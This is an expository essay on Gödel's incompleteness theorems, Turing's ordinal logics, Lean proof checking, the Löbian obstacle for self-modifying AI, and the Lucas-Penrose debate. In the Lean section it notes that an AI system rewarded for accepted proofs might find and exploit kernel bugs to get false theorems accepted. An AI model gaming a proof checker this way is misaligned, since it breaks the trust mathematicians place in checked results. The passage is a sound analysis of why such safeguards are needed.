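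For some purposes, a new axiom need not be true. If a system containing Robinson arithmetic is consistent, every universal arithmetical statement it proves is true, because the system would refute a false one. Consistency does not guarantee the truth of other arithmetical statements the system proves. For example, if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), but this second system proves the false sentence that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will stop.

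### Turing's ordinal logics

A machine could keep adding such axioms without end. Let F₀ be PA, and let each Fₙ₊₁ be Fₙ plus the reflection principles for Fₙ. F_ω then combines all of F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, and F_{ω+1} adds the reflection principles for F_ω. Turing studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He hoped that the sequence might make up for the incompleteness of each system.

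In one sense it does, because Turing proved that for every true universal statement there is a version of F_{ω+1} that proves it. A stage can have several versions because a formal system needs a program that lists its axioms, and different programs can describe the same stage.

A simpler example shows the trick. Let L be a program that lists the axioms of PA one by one and, after each axiom, tests Goldbach's conjecture on the next even number. If L finds a counterexample, it adds 0 = S0 to the list. If the conjecture is true, L lists exactly the axioms of PA, and the statement that L's axioms are consistent expresses the consistency of PA. PA proves that this statement implies Goldbach's conjecture, so adding it to PA gives a one-line proof of the conjecture. In Turing's construction the description of PA is fixed, but the program that lists the stages below ω allows a similar trick.

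We learn nothing from such a proof, because we must already know that Goldbach's conjecture is true to know that L lists only the axioms of PA. Pakhomov and colleagues explain that the proofs of both Turing's theorem and its later extension rely on descriptions of this kind.

Turing conjectured that the sequence would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman refuted this for the reflection principles Turing had used, but proved it for uniform reflection. Pakhomov and colleagues have worked out how far the sequence must go. If a true sentence consists of 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", starting with "for all", followed by a condition a program can check, then extending the sequence to a suitable description of ω^n + 1 is enough to prove it.

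Turing distinguished ingenuity from intuition, by which he meant spontaneous judgments that do not come from conscious reasoning. A single formal system would confine intuition to the choice of axioms and rules, but Gödel had shown that no such system is enough. Every step in Turing's ordinal logics is mechanical except recognizing that a given program describes an ordinal, meaning that its stages contain no infinite decreasing sequence. He assigned this step to intuition.

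No program can supply all of this intuition. If a program could list exactly the correct descriptions, another program could use that list to generate all true universal statements, which would solve the halting problem. A program can still recognize many correct descriptions, such as those of the ordinals below ε₀ in the notation we used for Goodstein's sequences. But the theorems proved using the descriptions it recognizes all belong to a single formal system, which is incomplete.

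It does not follow that people do better. Nobody has shown that people can recognize every correct description, and for the tricky ones they would need to know the answer in advance. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), some paths through the ordinals lead to every truth of arithmetic, but none of them has a definition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that …", where the rest mentions only numbers. Feferman stressed that his theorem has limited significance for what we can know. People can guess whether a description is correct, sometimes wrongly, but so could a neural network.

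### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

New axioms can also shorten proofs of statements that the old axioms already prove. Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 showed this for the move from reasoning about numbers to reasoning about sets of numbers. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a simple argument that applies to adding a single axiom.

Adding Con(F) to F as an axiom shortens some proofs by more than any computable function allows. Suppose there were a computable function h such that every theorem of F with a proof of n symbols in F + Con(F) had a proof of at most h(n) symbols in F. For any sentence B, F + Con(F) proves Con(F) ∨ B in a few lines, while F proves it exactly when F + ¬Con(F) proves B. We could therefore decide whether F + ¬Con(F) proves B by checking every text up to the length that h allows for a proof of Con(F) ∨ B in F. But F + ¬Con(F) is consistent, by the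 second incompleteness theorem, and no program can decide provability in a consistent system that contains Robinson arithmetic, so h does not exist.

Sentences like Con(F) ∨ B are not interesting in themselves, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a stronger system has a shorter proof of a given conjecture. A machine that tries a stronger system also has to record which axioms each proof uses.

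### What accepting a Lean proof commits one to

Most machine-written proofs that mathematicians rely on are in Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* starts its account of what one has to trust with the statement being proved. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks it means.

Next come the axioms, which a single command lists for any theorem. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

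- Propositional extensionality: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Quotient soundness: if we form a new type by identifying objects that stand in some relation, related objects become equal in it.
- Choice: from the fact that a type has at least one member, we can obtain a member.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Versions of Lean released in July 2026 fixed two that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes the other, which worked even against Comparator, a tool that compares a proof with a trusted copy of the statement and can run several kernels. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open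 problem about whole numbers, also passed an independent kernel because that kernel had an unrelated bug.

The reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. This is sensible, since a system rewarded for accepted proofs might come across such bugs and exploit them.

A stronger safeguard is to prove that the kernel follows its rules. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro describes a checker written in Lean that can check all of Mathlib in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the standard kernel. He has proved parts of it correct, and he found a bug in the standard kernel when he could not prove a property he needed. An expression nested about 16 million levels deep overflowed a fixed-size field, and the kernel then treated the expression as containing no variables, which made it possible to derive a contradiction.

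The second incompleteness theorem prevents Lean from proving that its own rules are consistent, if they are, but not from proving that a checker follows those rules. The same limit applies to the proof assistant HOL Light. John Harrison used it to prove the consistency of a version without the axiom that an infinite set exists, but he had to add a stronger axiom to prove the consistency of the full system.

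Carneiro has also measured the strength of Lean's rules. He says in an online exchange (Huỳnh and Carneiro, 2021) that he proved Lean is equiconsistent with ZFC plus, for each number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible sizes, meaning that if either system is consistent, so is the other.

Two equiconsistent systems can still prove different theorems, as ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) do. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino proved that Lean and the extended ZFC prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, which are about numbers and sets of numbers. In their example, if the twin prime conjecture were proved in Lean, someone who accepts ZFC and the inaccessible sizes should accept that the conjecture is true. Knowing only that Lean is consistent would not be enough. It would be enough for the Riemann hypothesis, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a universal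 arithmetical statement.

Lean is stronger than ZFC, but some questions that ZFC leaves open remain open in Lean. Carneiro notes in another exchange (Carneiro and Paz, 2024) that the continuum hypothesis is independent of Lean as well.

### Machines that rely on their own future proofs

The kernel avoids Löb's obstacle because it inspects every proof. A machine that must rely on proofs it has not seen, including its own future ones, cannot avoid the obstacle so easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

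Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove in F that the action is safe, and it considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. To conclude that an action of the successor will be safe, the machine must prove in F that if F proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, F proves this implication only if F already proves that the action is safe. The machine would therefore have to examine all the successor's possible actions in advance, and then there would be little point in building it.

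The machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if F proves the reflection principles for that system. But that successor can approve only machines with still weaker systems, and these soon become too weak to be useful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a partial solution in which all generations use the same axioms, which include an unspecified number κ. Each machine accepts its successor's theorems with κ − 1 in place of κ. This suits goals such as "nothing goes wrong for κ steps", but not goals with no limit on the number of steps.

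Other researchers replaced proof with probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences can also assign nearly accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Allowing this small error avoids the paradox behind Tarski's theorem.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that gives each mathematical sentence a probability and revises it every day as a prover lists more theorems of F. The probabilities can be read as prices in a market where fast programs, called traders, buy and sell shares in sentences, and a share pays 1 if its sentence turns out to be true. The program sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If it kept underpricing the theorems in some easily recognizable family, a trader could profit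 without limit by buying shares in them, so their prices must eventually approach 1, often long before the prover reaches the proofs.

These probabilities have several of the properties that Löb's theorem denies to proofs, at least in the long run:

- If the program expects its later probability for a sentence to be above 90%, it already gives the sentence a probability of about 90% or more on that condition.
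- It becomes nearly certain that F has no contradiction within n symbols, even for lengths that grow as fast as any computable function of the number of days.
- Its probability for Con(F), if F is consistent, approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The program therefore has reason to rely on its future judgments without a proof that they are right. But the guarantees put no limit on how long the probabilities take to become good, and the program is far too slow to run in practice. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a set of notes on this research, finds no fully satisfactory solution to the problem of self-trust as of 2026. Logical induction also assumes that its axioms are true, so if F is consistent but proves a false sentence, the probability of that sentence approaches 1, as it does for any other theorem.

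## Judging the argument that people see truths a machine cannot

The argument that people see truths a machine cannot rests on the fact that a consistent system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G, yet most people who follow Gödel's proof become convinced that G is true. The American logician Emil Post wrote in 1941 that once someone has built a reasoning machine, we can prove a theorem that the machine does not prove. According to *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020), Post concluded on further thought that this shows at most that man cannot build a machine that does all the thinking he can, and doesn't show that man is not a machine.

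Ernest Nagel and James Newman were cautious too. Their popular book *Gödel's Proof* (1958) claimed only that the human mind is more powerful than the machines people had so far conceived. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas went further, arguing in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem proves mechanism false. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

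### The argument in steps

1. Take any machine that someone puts forward as the equal of a human mind in arithmetic.
2. The statements it can produce as true are the theorems of a consistent formal system F, which has a Gödel sentence G.
3. The machine cannot produce G.
4. A person can see that G is true.
5. So the machine is not the person's equal.

The first incompleteness theorem shows that a machine confined to a consistent F cannot produce G. People disagree about whether we can always find G, and whether a person can always see that it is true.

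An obvious answer is to add G to the machine as an axiom. Lucas replies that this makes a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. He describes the dispute as a game in which the mechanist first names a machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. He claims only to differ from each machine, not to be better than all of them together or even better on the whole than any one of them. In Lucas (1968), *Satan stultified*, he calls the argument a schema for disproving any particular version of mechanism.

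Penrose used Turing's theorem instead of Gödel's, and applied it to all mathematicians together. We can restate his argument with the program W from Avigad's proof. Suppose one program captured every method by which mathematicians establish that a program runs forever, and W used these methods in its search. If the methods never go wrong, then, as before, W runs forever on its own text and the methods cannot establish this. But we have just established it, so the program did not capture all our methods. This argument assumes that the methods never go wrong, just as Lucas's assumes that F is consistent, so the objections to Lucas apply here too.

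Both arguments are about idealized people. Actual people will only ever write down a finite amount, and a machine could print all of it from a stored list. Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, adds that the person in the argument must also understand statements of unlimited length. Lucas accepts some idealization because he is interested in what people could do, not in what they do before they die. That seems fair, since the machine gets unlimited time and memory too. But it means asking actual people can't test the claim that a person sees the truth of G.

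### Finding the machine's Gödel sentence

The Finnish philosopher Panu Raatikainen objects that a machine has no Gödel sentence until someone decides how to read its output. A Turing machine prints strings of symbols, which we can treat as numbers. In the code based on prime factorization, 2,430 stands for 0 = 0, but another code could use the same number for 0 = S0, and the choice of code can change the whole theory. Raatikainen points out in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that, for any two consistent formal systems that contain Robinson arithmetic, a program can match their sentences one to one so that theorems correspond to theorems. The same machine therefore lists the theorems of Robinson arithmetic under one code and those of ZFC under another, and ZFC easily proves the Gödel sentence of Robinson arithmetic.

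Lucas can meet this objection by choosing an interpretation in advance, and a prover that writes its theorems in Lean already has one. The objection is still useful because it shifts the question from machines to theories. Raatikainen thinks we should ask whether some formal system captures everything people can prove.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a harder problem in his 1967 reply to Lucas, now available as Benacerraf (2003), *God, the Devil, and Gödel*. To write down a machine's Gödel sentence, you need its program and some understanding of how it works. A program equal to a human mind might be too complicated for any human mind to understand, so we could be machines without being able to find out which ones.

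Lucas answers that a mechanist who calls him a machine must mean some definite machine, and that it must be possible in principle to know which. In a 1996 talk, which appears as Lucas (2003), *The Gödelian Argument*, he adds that he would not have to study the program alone. Michael Dummett had suggested to him that all the world's mathematicians could help, and by 1996 computers could too.

More helpers might overcome the complexity, but size is not the only difficulty. The program L from the discussion of Turing's ordinal logics lists the axioms of PA and adds 0 = S0 if it ever finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. L is a few lines long, and writing down its Gödel sentence is routine. That sentence is true exactly when L's axioms are consistent, so one has to know that Goldbach's conjecture is true to see that the sentence is true, even if L lists precisely the axioms of PA,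 a system we know well. Benacerraf seems to have had something like this in mind when he told Lucas that showing a Gödel sentence to be true "depends very much on how he is given" the system.

Raatikainen grants that Lucas refutes one kind of mechanist. Suppose someone claims that people can prove exactly the theorems of a particular system F, that they can prove this claim with mathematical certainty, and that they can prove F consistent. Then F would prove its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. But a mechanist doesn't need to claim so much, since one might have good scientific evidence that the brain works like some program without having a mathematical proof of it.

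### Whether the Gödel sentence follows from the axioms

Another objection is that G does not follow from the first-order axioms of PA, since, as we saw, it is false in some non-standard models. Anyone who thinks they see that G follows from those axioms is mistaken, and a well-designed machine would not make that mistake.

This is a good objection to popular versions of the argument, which often present G as something the axioms imply but the machine misses. It does not refute Lucas, who claims that G is true of the ordinary numbers. He discusses a system that adds ¬G to the usual axioms, and compares it to an odd geometry that is consistent "but rather wrong". He also notes that we can call G true or false without breaking PA's rules, but that only one choice describes standard arithmetic.

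The objection does show that Lucas needs more than the axioms and logic. To reach G, he has to know that PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, or at least that they are consistent. Most people do know this about PA, but a machine can have the same information. Second-order arithmetic, for example, proves that PA is consistent and therefore that G is true. The person has no advantage over a machine that works in second-order arithmetic, and seems to have one over a machine that works in PA only because the person is using stronger assumptions.

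Lucas also mistakenly claims that a consistent system can prove only truths. PA + ¬G is consistent, but it proves the false sentence ¬G. This error does not undermine his argument, because G is a universal arithmetical statement, and any such statement that a consistent system does not refute is true.

### Seeing that the system is consistent

When Lucas first tried his argument on Hilary Putnam, Putnam replied that Gödel's proof establishes only "if F is consistent, then G". F proves this conditional as well, as we saw in the derivation of the second incompleteness theorem. To conclude G, a person must also know that F is consistent, which Gödel's proof does not establish. Putnam had already accused Nagel and Newman of a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple".

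Nagel and Newman answered that Putnam had dogmatically assumed that a machine could construct every conceivable proof of its own consistency. Putnam didn't need this assumption, because he pointed out only that nobody had shown that a person can prove the machine consistent. If we assume from the start that people have proofs of consistency that no machine could produce, the argument no longer needs Gödel's theorem.

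One of Lucas's two replies is that the second incompleteness theorem rules out only a formal proof of F's consistency inside F, and people are free to go outside F and to argue informally. He cites Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent. This works for PA, but Gentzen's proof is easy to formalize, so a machine can use it too. And in Lucas's argument, F is supposed to include everything a person can prove, so no human proof is left outside it. Lucas could say that some human arguments are as certain as any proof but impossible to formalize. Raatikainen notes that this claim is much stronger than the one Lucas set out to establish, and that Gödel's theorems do not support it.

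The other reply puts the burden on the mechanist. Lucas asks the mechanist whether the proposed machine can prove its own Gödel sentence, G. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent, and Lucas rejects it as a model of the mind. If the answer is no, there is something the machine cannot prove, so it is consistent, and therefore G is true.

But G is equivalent to "F does not prove G", so a mechanist who answers no has told Lucas that G is true. A second machine that accepted that answer would reach the same conclusion just as easily. A mechanist could also honestly answer "I don't know", since a machine can be consistent without anyone being able to confirm it. Krajewski objects that the rules of the game require mechanists to propose only consistent machines. No program can tell which machines are consistent, as we saw in Cheng's proof, so the rules already assume that the mechanist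 can do something no program can.

Raatikainen shows that someone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could settle every universal arithmetical statement. Let S be such a statement, and add it to Robinson arithmetic as an axiom. If S is true, the new system has only true axioms, so it is consistent. If S is false, Robinson arithmetic refutes it, as we saw, so the new system is inconsistent. Whoever can tell whether the system is consistent can therefore tell whether S is true. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a universal arithmetical statement, so such a person could settle it by judging whether Robinson arithmetic with one more axiom is consistent. The proof that settled it in November 2026 took 17 million lines of Lean.

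Our confidence in consistency depends on the system. Raatikainen thinks that we are certain about Robinson arithmetic and almost as certain about PA. There is room for some doubt about second-order arithmetic and more about ZFC, and the main evidence that the strongest axioms about large infinite sets are consistent is that nobody has found a contradiction yet. Krajewski's example of a system that people could not see to be either consistent or inconsistent was New Foundations, a set theory that Quine proposed in 1937. Its consistency was an open problem for decades, until Randall Holmes found a long and intricate proof, which Sky Wilshaw finished checking in Lean in 2024.

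### Answering every machine

Lucas could stop claiming to see the consistency of every system and say that he needs only one sentence per machine. The American philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that this does not help him. Lewis used the name Lucas arithmetic for PA plus all the further statements that Lucas's way of reasoning justifies. He accepted that no machine produces exactly the statements of Lucas arithmetic, but saw no reason to think that Lucas could produce them all either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that he needs only one sentence of Lucas arithmetic, the one that the machine in front of him can't produce.

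But he has to recognize that sentence as true. Suppose the machine lists everything that Lucas will ever prove. Its Gödel sentence belongs to Lucas arithmetic if all its theorems do, but to know that they do, he would have to check infinitely many theorems. So Lewis's objection leads back to Putnam's.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested a machine that adds Gödel sentences to itself automatically, continuing through the ordinals as in Turing's sequences of systems. Lucas admits that no algorithm names all the ordinals the machine would need, but he thinks people can always invent new names by ingenuity when the old ones run out. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that any person would at some point "reach the limits of his own ability to Gödelize". Neither Lucas nor Hofstadter proved his claim, and it is hard to see how either could.

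There is a proof that no fixed procedure can take Lucas's side in the game, even under the very weak requirements Krajewski sets. The procedure receives the text of a program that asserts arithmetical statements. If those statements are consistent, the procedure must answer with an arithmetical sentence, true or false, that the program does not assert.

Let M be a machine that runs this procedure on all programs side by side and asserts every answer it gets. M is itself one of these programs. If M's statements were consistent, the procedure's answer to M would be a sentence that M does not assert. But M asserts all the procedure's answers, so its statements are inconsistent, and anyone who played the game by following the procedure would eventually contradict himself.

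Lucas doesn't accept that he follows a procedure. He calls his argument a style of reasoning that an intelligent mind can adapt to each new case but that nobody can specify completely. That may be true, but then he is assuming that human reasoning goes beyond every procedure, which is what he needed to prove.

### When people contradict themselves

If human reasoning is inconsistent, the argument fails for a different reason, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines.

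This could have happened to a careful thinker like the German logician Gottlob Frege. In 1893 he published axioms from which he meant to derive arithmetic, and he considered them laws of logic. One of them implies that every condition determines a set. In 1902 the English philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it is not, so the axioms are inconsistent. If someone had built a machine on these axioms in 1900 and Frege had used Lucas's argument against it, he would have been sure that the axioms were true and would have declared the machine's Gödel sentence true as well. But inconsistent axioms prove every sentence, including this one. Since the sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, it is false, and Frege would have mistaken his error for insight.

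Lucas responds that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". An inconsistent machine would assert any statement, while people reject most statements and give up an axiom once they see it leads to a contradiction. He expects that if simple arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, we would replace our axioms, as people did after Russell's letter. Penrose makes a similar point about errors that mathematicians make and later correct.

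This describes real mathematicians well, but it doesn't show that they are consistent. People don't derive everything from their contradictory beliefs, because they usually don't notice the contradiction. Krajewski points out that ordinary mathematics carried on smoothly while its theory of sets was contradictory. A program can also imitate the desire to be consistent and the readiness to correct mistakes. Feferman asks whether even a mathematician who corrected every error in the end could know with mathematical certainty that he was consistent, which Lucas's argument requires.

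Lucas also considers a machine that hides contradictions by rejecting the longer proof whenever it has proofs of both a sentence and its negation. This is nearly the same as accepting only Rosser proofs, and as we saw, F can prove that 0 = S0 has no Rosser proof. So the machine can, in a sense, prove its own consistency. Lucas finds the rule irrational because the machine accepts a form of argument on one occasion and refuses it on another, only to avoid an unwelcome result. That is a reasonable objection to the rule as a way of doing mathematics, but whether people ever reason like this is a question for psychologists.

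The British philosopher C. H. Whiteley tried to show that Lucas has the same limitation as the machines. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (Whiteley, 1962) offers the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he can't consistently assert it, the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. Whiteley thought that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could not settle whether mechanism is true, and he did not defend mechanism himself.

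The comparison is imperfect. The Gödel sentence is a definite claim about sums and products, whereas it's unclear what counts as Lucas asserting something consistently, and Whiteley's sentence is uncomfortably close to "this sentence is false". Lucas can also reply that he wants to show a difference between people and machines, not that people have no limits. Still, Whiteley has identified the weak point in Lucas's argument. A person who sees that a machine's Gödel sentence is true is looking at the machine from outside. If Lucas were a machine, he could not prove his own Gödel sentence, and his success with other machines' sentences would be no evidence about his own.

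### Machines that make mistakes

Turing discussed the argument before Lucas did, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He considered the objection that a machine must sometimes fail to give an answer where a mathematician would search for new methods and eventually find one. He asked that the machine be treated fairly, since it could be made to give occasional wrong answers instead of none, and mathematicians also make blunders when they try out new techniques. He concluded that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent, but that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

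Turing returned to the subject in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that people often give wrong answers, so we shouldn't be too pleased when a machine gives one. He added that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines, and that a person who catches out one machine has won a "petty triumph" over that machine only. Lucas replies that a person needs to catch out only one machine, provided it is the one the mechanist has named.

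A very simple machine of the kind Turing had in mind decides whether a program ever stops by running it for a billion steps. If the program is still running, the machine answers that it never stops. The undecidability of the halting problem doesn't prevent this machine from answering every question, including the ones about W that no error-free machine can answer. But some of its answers are wrong. For example, it says that a program computing the Goodstein sequence from 4 never stops, when the program does stop after far more than a billion steps.

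A better machine can revise its verdicts. It goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order, as in Henkin's proof, and provisionally accepts each one while searching for contradictions between PA and the sentences accepted so far. When it finds one, it replaces the last sentence involved with its negation and starts again on the sentences after that. The first sentence changes at most once. After that, the second changes at most once more, and so on. So if PA is consistent, every sentence of arithmetic eventually gets a final verdict, and the final verdicts never contradict each other. The machine can do this, though no formal system can, because nobody can tell from its record which verdicts are final, so no program can list them. Putnam said that programs that change their minds "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies".

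The logician Hartley Rogers suggested to Lucas a similar machine that adopts unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture and drops them if they cause a contradiction. Lucas replied, correctly, that it might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence. PA + ¬G is consistent, so if our machine reaches ¬G before G, it accepts ¬G and never finds a reason to retract it. Changing the order of the sentences wouldn't remove all the errors. A formula of arithmetic can express "the machine's final verdict is to accept A", so if every final verdict were correct, that formula would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

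Lucas also claimed that we could still apply Gödel's method to such a machine, but this works only in part. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that is true exactly when the machine does not finally accept it. D is therefore false if the machine finally accepts it and true if the machine finally rejects it, so anyone can see that a final verdict on D will be wrong. But to know whether D is true, we would have to know the final verdict, and at any given time the machine's current verdict may still change.

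The theorem therefore does not apply to a fallible machine, but the machine's output alone can never count as a proof. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, since the output has roughly the same standing as a mathematician's hunch. If Lean's kernel checks the machine's proposed proofs, the resulting theorems are reliable, but the incompleteness theorem applies again.

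### Accurate, trusted and human-level

The computer scientists Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan have recently turned this trade-off into a theorem about AI. As Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define it, an AI system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". They use three more definitions:

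- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. If it makes random choices, every answer that it could possibly give must be correct.
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may rely on a proof, on tests or on both.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system has all three properties.

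The simplest case is a system A that always gives some output, makes no random choices, and has to decide whether a given program stops. One can construct a program that first runs A on the program's own text. If A answers that the program stops, the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops at once.

If A answered that this program stops, A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore doesn't give that answer, and so the program stops. People who trust A have thus proved in a few lines a fact that A cannot output.

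The general version also covers systems that make random choices or run forever. Here the program takes two inputs, the text of a program P and a record of a run of A. It checks whether the record is a genuine run of A on P that ends with the answer that P always stops. If so, the program runs P on the same two inputs and outputs the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise it outputs 0. If A is accurate, this program always stops, because it runs P only when A has answered that P always stops. But A can't give that answer about the program itself. If it did, we could run the program on its own text and the record of A's run, and its output would have to be "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible. This step also requires A to be accurate, a condition that the paper's lemma leaves out. An inaccurate A could give that answer, and the program would then call itself forever.

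Panigrahy and Sharan also have a version without infinite searches. For a fixed number of steps T, a program asks A whether that same program will stop within T steps. The program stops only if A answers that it won't. An accurate A can't give this answer in much less than T steps, because the program would then stop in time, making the answer wrong. So the program doesn't stop within T steps. People who trust A can show this in a proof whose length does not depend on T, while A must either abstain or work for about T steps. The same holds for whether a path connects two points in a network of size T. Another version allows A to give probabilities that are off by up to a quarter.

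They stress that they aren't repeating Lucas and Penrose's claim that people surpass every machine, and they allow that an accurate system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

A person's proof for the first program has the form "if A is accurate, the program stops". Anyone can prove this conditional, and so can a machine. The person then assumes that A is accurate and concludes that the program stops, which the definition of human-level reasoning counts as a provably correct solution. But if the person trusts A because of tests, the solution is no more certain than the tests. Putnam made the same objection to Lucas, with "consistent" in place of "accurate".

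Suppose we give the same assumption to a second machine, B. It can go through the same few lines and output that the program stops, so it does as well as the people who trust A. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly point out that if someone improves A to handle the troublesome program, the improved system will have a troublesome program of its own. But to solve the new problem, people need a new assumption, that the improved system is accurate too, and any machine given that assumption can also solve it.

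A is the only system that cannot use the assumption that A is accurate. If it did, it would conclude that the program stops and give that answer. The program would then loop forever, so A would be inaccurate.

People are in the same position when a program's behavior depends on their answer. Suppose a computer asks Ann whether the program it is running will ever stop. If she types "yes", the program loops forever, and if she types anything else, it stops. If Ann always replies and is never wrong, she won't type "yes", so the program will stop. Any machine that assumes this about her can prove in advance that the program will stop, but Ann can't give that answer without being wrong.

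## Judging what can be proved about minds and machines: Gödel's disjunction and Penrose's second argument

Lucas and Penrose concluded from the incompleteness theorems that no machine can match the human mind in mathematics. Gödel believed this too, but he did not think the theorems prove it. In his Gibbs Lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, he drew a weaker conclusion, that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof can ever settle, or both. This is Gödel's disjunction, which he called a "mathematically established fact".

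### Three claims about F, K and T

The reasoning concerns three collections of sentences, for which the Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, uses the letters F, K and T:

- F contains the sentences that a given formal system proves. The system must include enough arithmetic for the incompleteness theorems to apply.
- K contains the absolutely provable sentences, which an idealized human mathematician can prove by any convincing means.
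- T contains the true sentences.

Gödel called T "objective" mathematics and K "subjective" mathematics. The argument assumes that K contains only truths. He made three claims, in this order:

1. If F contains only truths, it does not contain all of them. Such a system is consistent, so Con(F) is true, but by the second incompleteness theorem F does not prove it.
2. If people can prove that F contains only truths, they can also prove something that F cannot. They can infer that F is consistent, so Con(F) is in K but not in F.
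3. Either no formal system proves exactly the sentences in K, or there is a true sentence of arithmetic that people can neither prove nor refute.

To derive the disjunction, suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the sentences in K. Since K contains only truths, F proves only truths, so Con(F) is true but F cannot prove it. Con(F) is therefore not in K, and its negation is not in K either because it is false, so people can never prove or refute Con(F). By Matiyasevich's theorem, Con(F) is equivalent to the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers. If the mind is a machine, then, some polynomial equation has no whole-number solution, but no human could ever prove that it has none.

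Lucas's argument and Penrose's first argument are versions of the claim about F and K that leave out the condition that people can prove F correct. Gödel kept the condition. He allowed that some system might prove exactly the sentences in K, as long as we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it proves is true. The mind would then be a machine that cannot fully understand its own workings, and Gödel remarked that we would mistake this inability for boundlessness of the mind.

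### What Gödel believed

Gödel was convinced that no machine equals the mind and that human reason can settle every mathematical question. His theorems do not contradict this optimism, because they concern one formal system at a time.

But Gödel did not think he could prove either belief. The obstacle was a family of paradoxes that arise when we apply concepts such as truth and proof to themselves, as in a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. According to the logician Hao Wang, who recorded their conversations, Gödel expected that if someone resolved these paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine".

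Gödel also thought that both alternatives count against materialism. If no machine equals the mind, he argued, the mind is more than the working of the brain, which seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. If some problems are beyond human proof, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. In *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, the logician Arnon Avron (2020) objects that the step from mind to brain relies on a non-mathematical assumption, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical machine can. Penrose rejects this assumption because he thinks that thought depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate.

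### Axioms for absolute provability

Logicians have exact definitions of a formal system and of arithmetical truth, but not of K. In the 1980s William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro, following earlier work by John Myhill, wrote down axioms for K instead of defining it. If KA means that A is absolutely provable, the axioms are:

- KA, for every A that is a truth of first-order logic.
- (K(A → B) ∧ KA) → KB. People can use modus ponens.
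- KA → A. What people can prove is true.
- KA → KKA. If people can prove something, they can prove that they can.

Epistemic arithmetic (EA) consists of PA and these axioms, with induction extended to formulas that contain K. It also includes KA for each of its axioms A. EAT adds a truth symbol that applies to the sentences of EA and obeys Tarski's rules. For example, "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true.

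Provability in a formal system also satisfies the axioms about modus ponens and KKA, which are two of Löb's conditions, but the axiom KA → A is different. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system F cannot prove □A → A for every A, where □A means that F proves A. If K worked like □, the axioms would be contradictory. The diagonal lemma would give a sentence D equivalent to "D is not absolutely provable". If D were absolutely provable, it would be true, and so it would not be absolutely provable. Hence D is not absolutely provable. Since D is equivalent to this, we have proved D, so D is absolutely provable, which is a contradiction. Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 published results of this kind.

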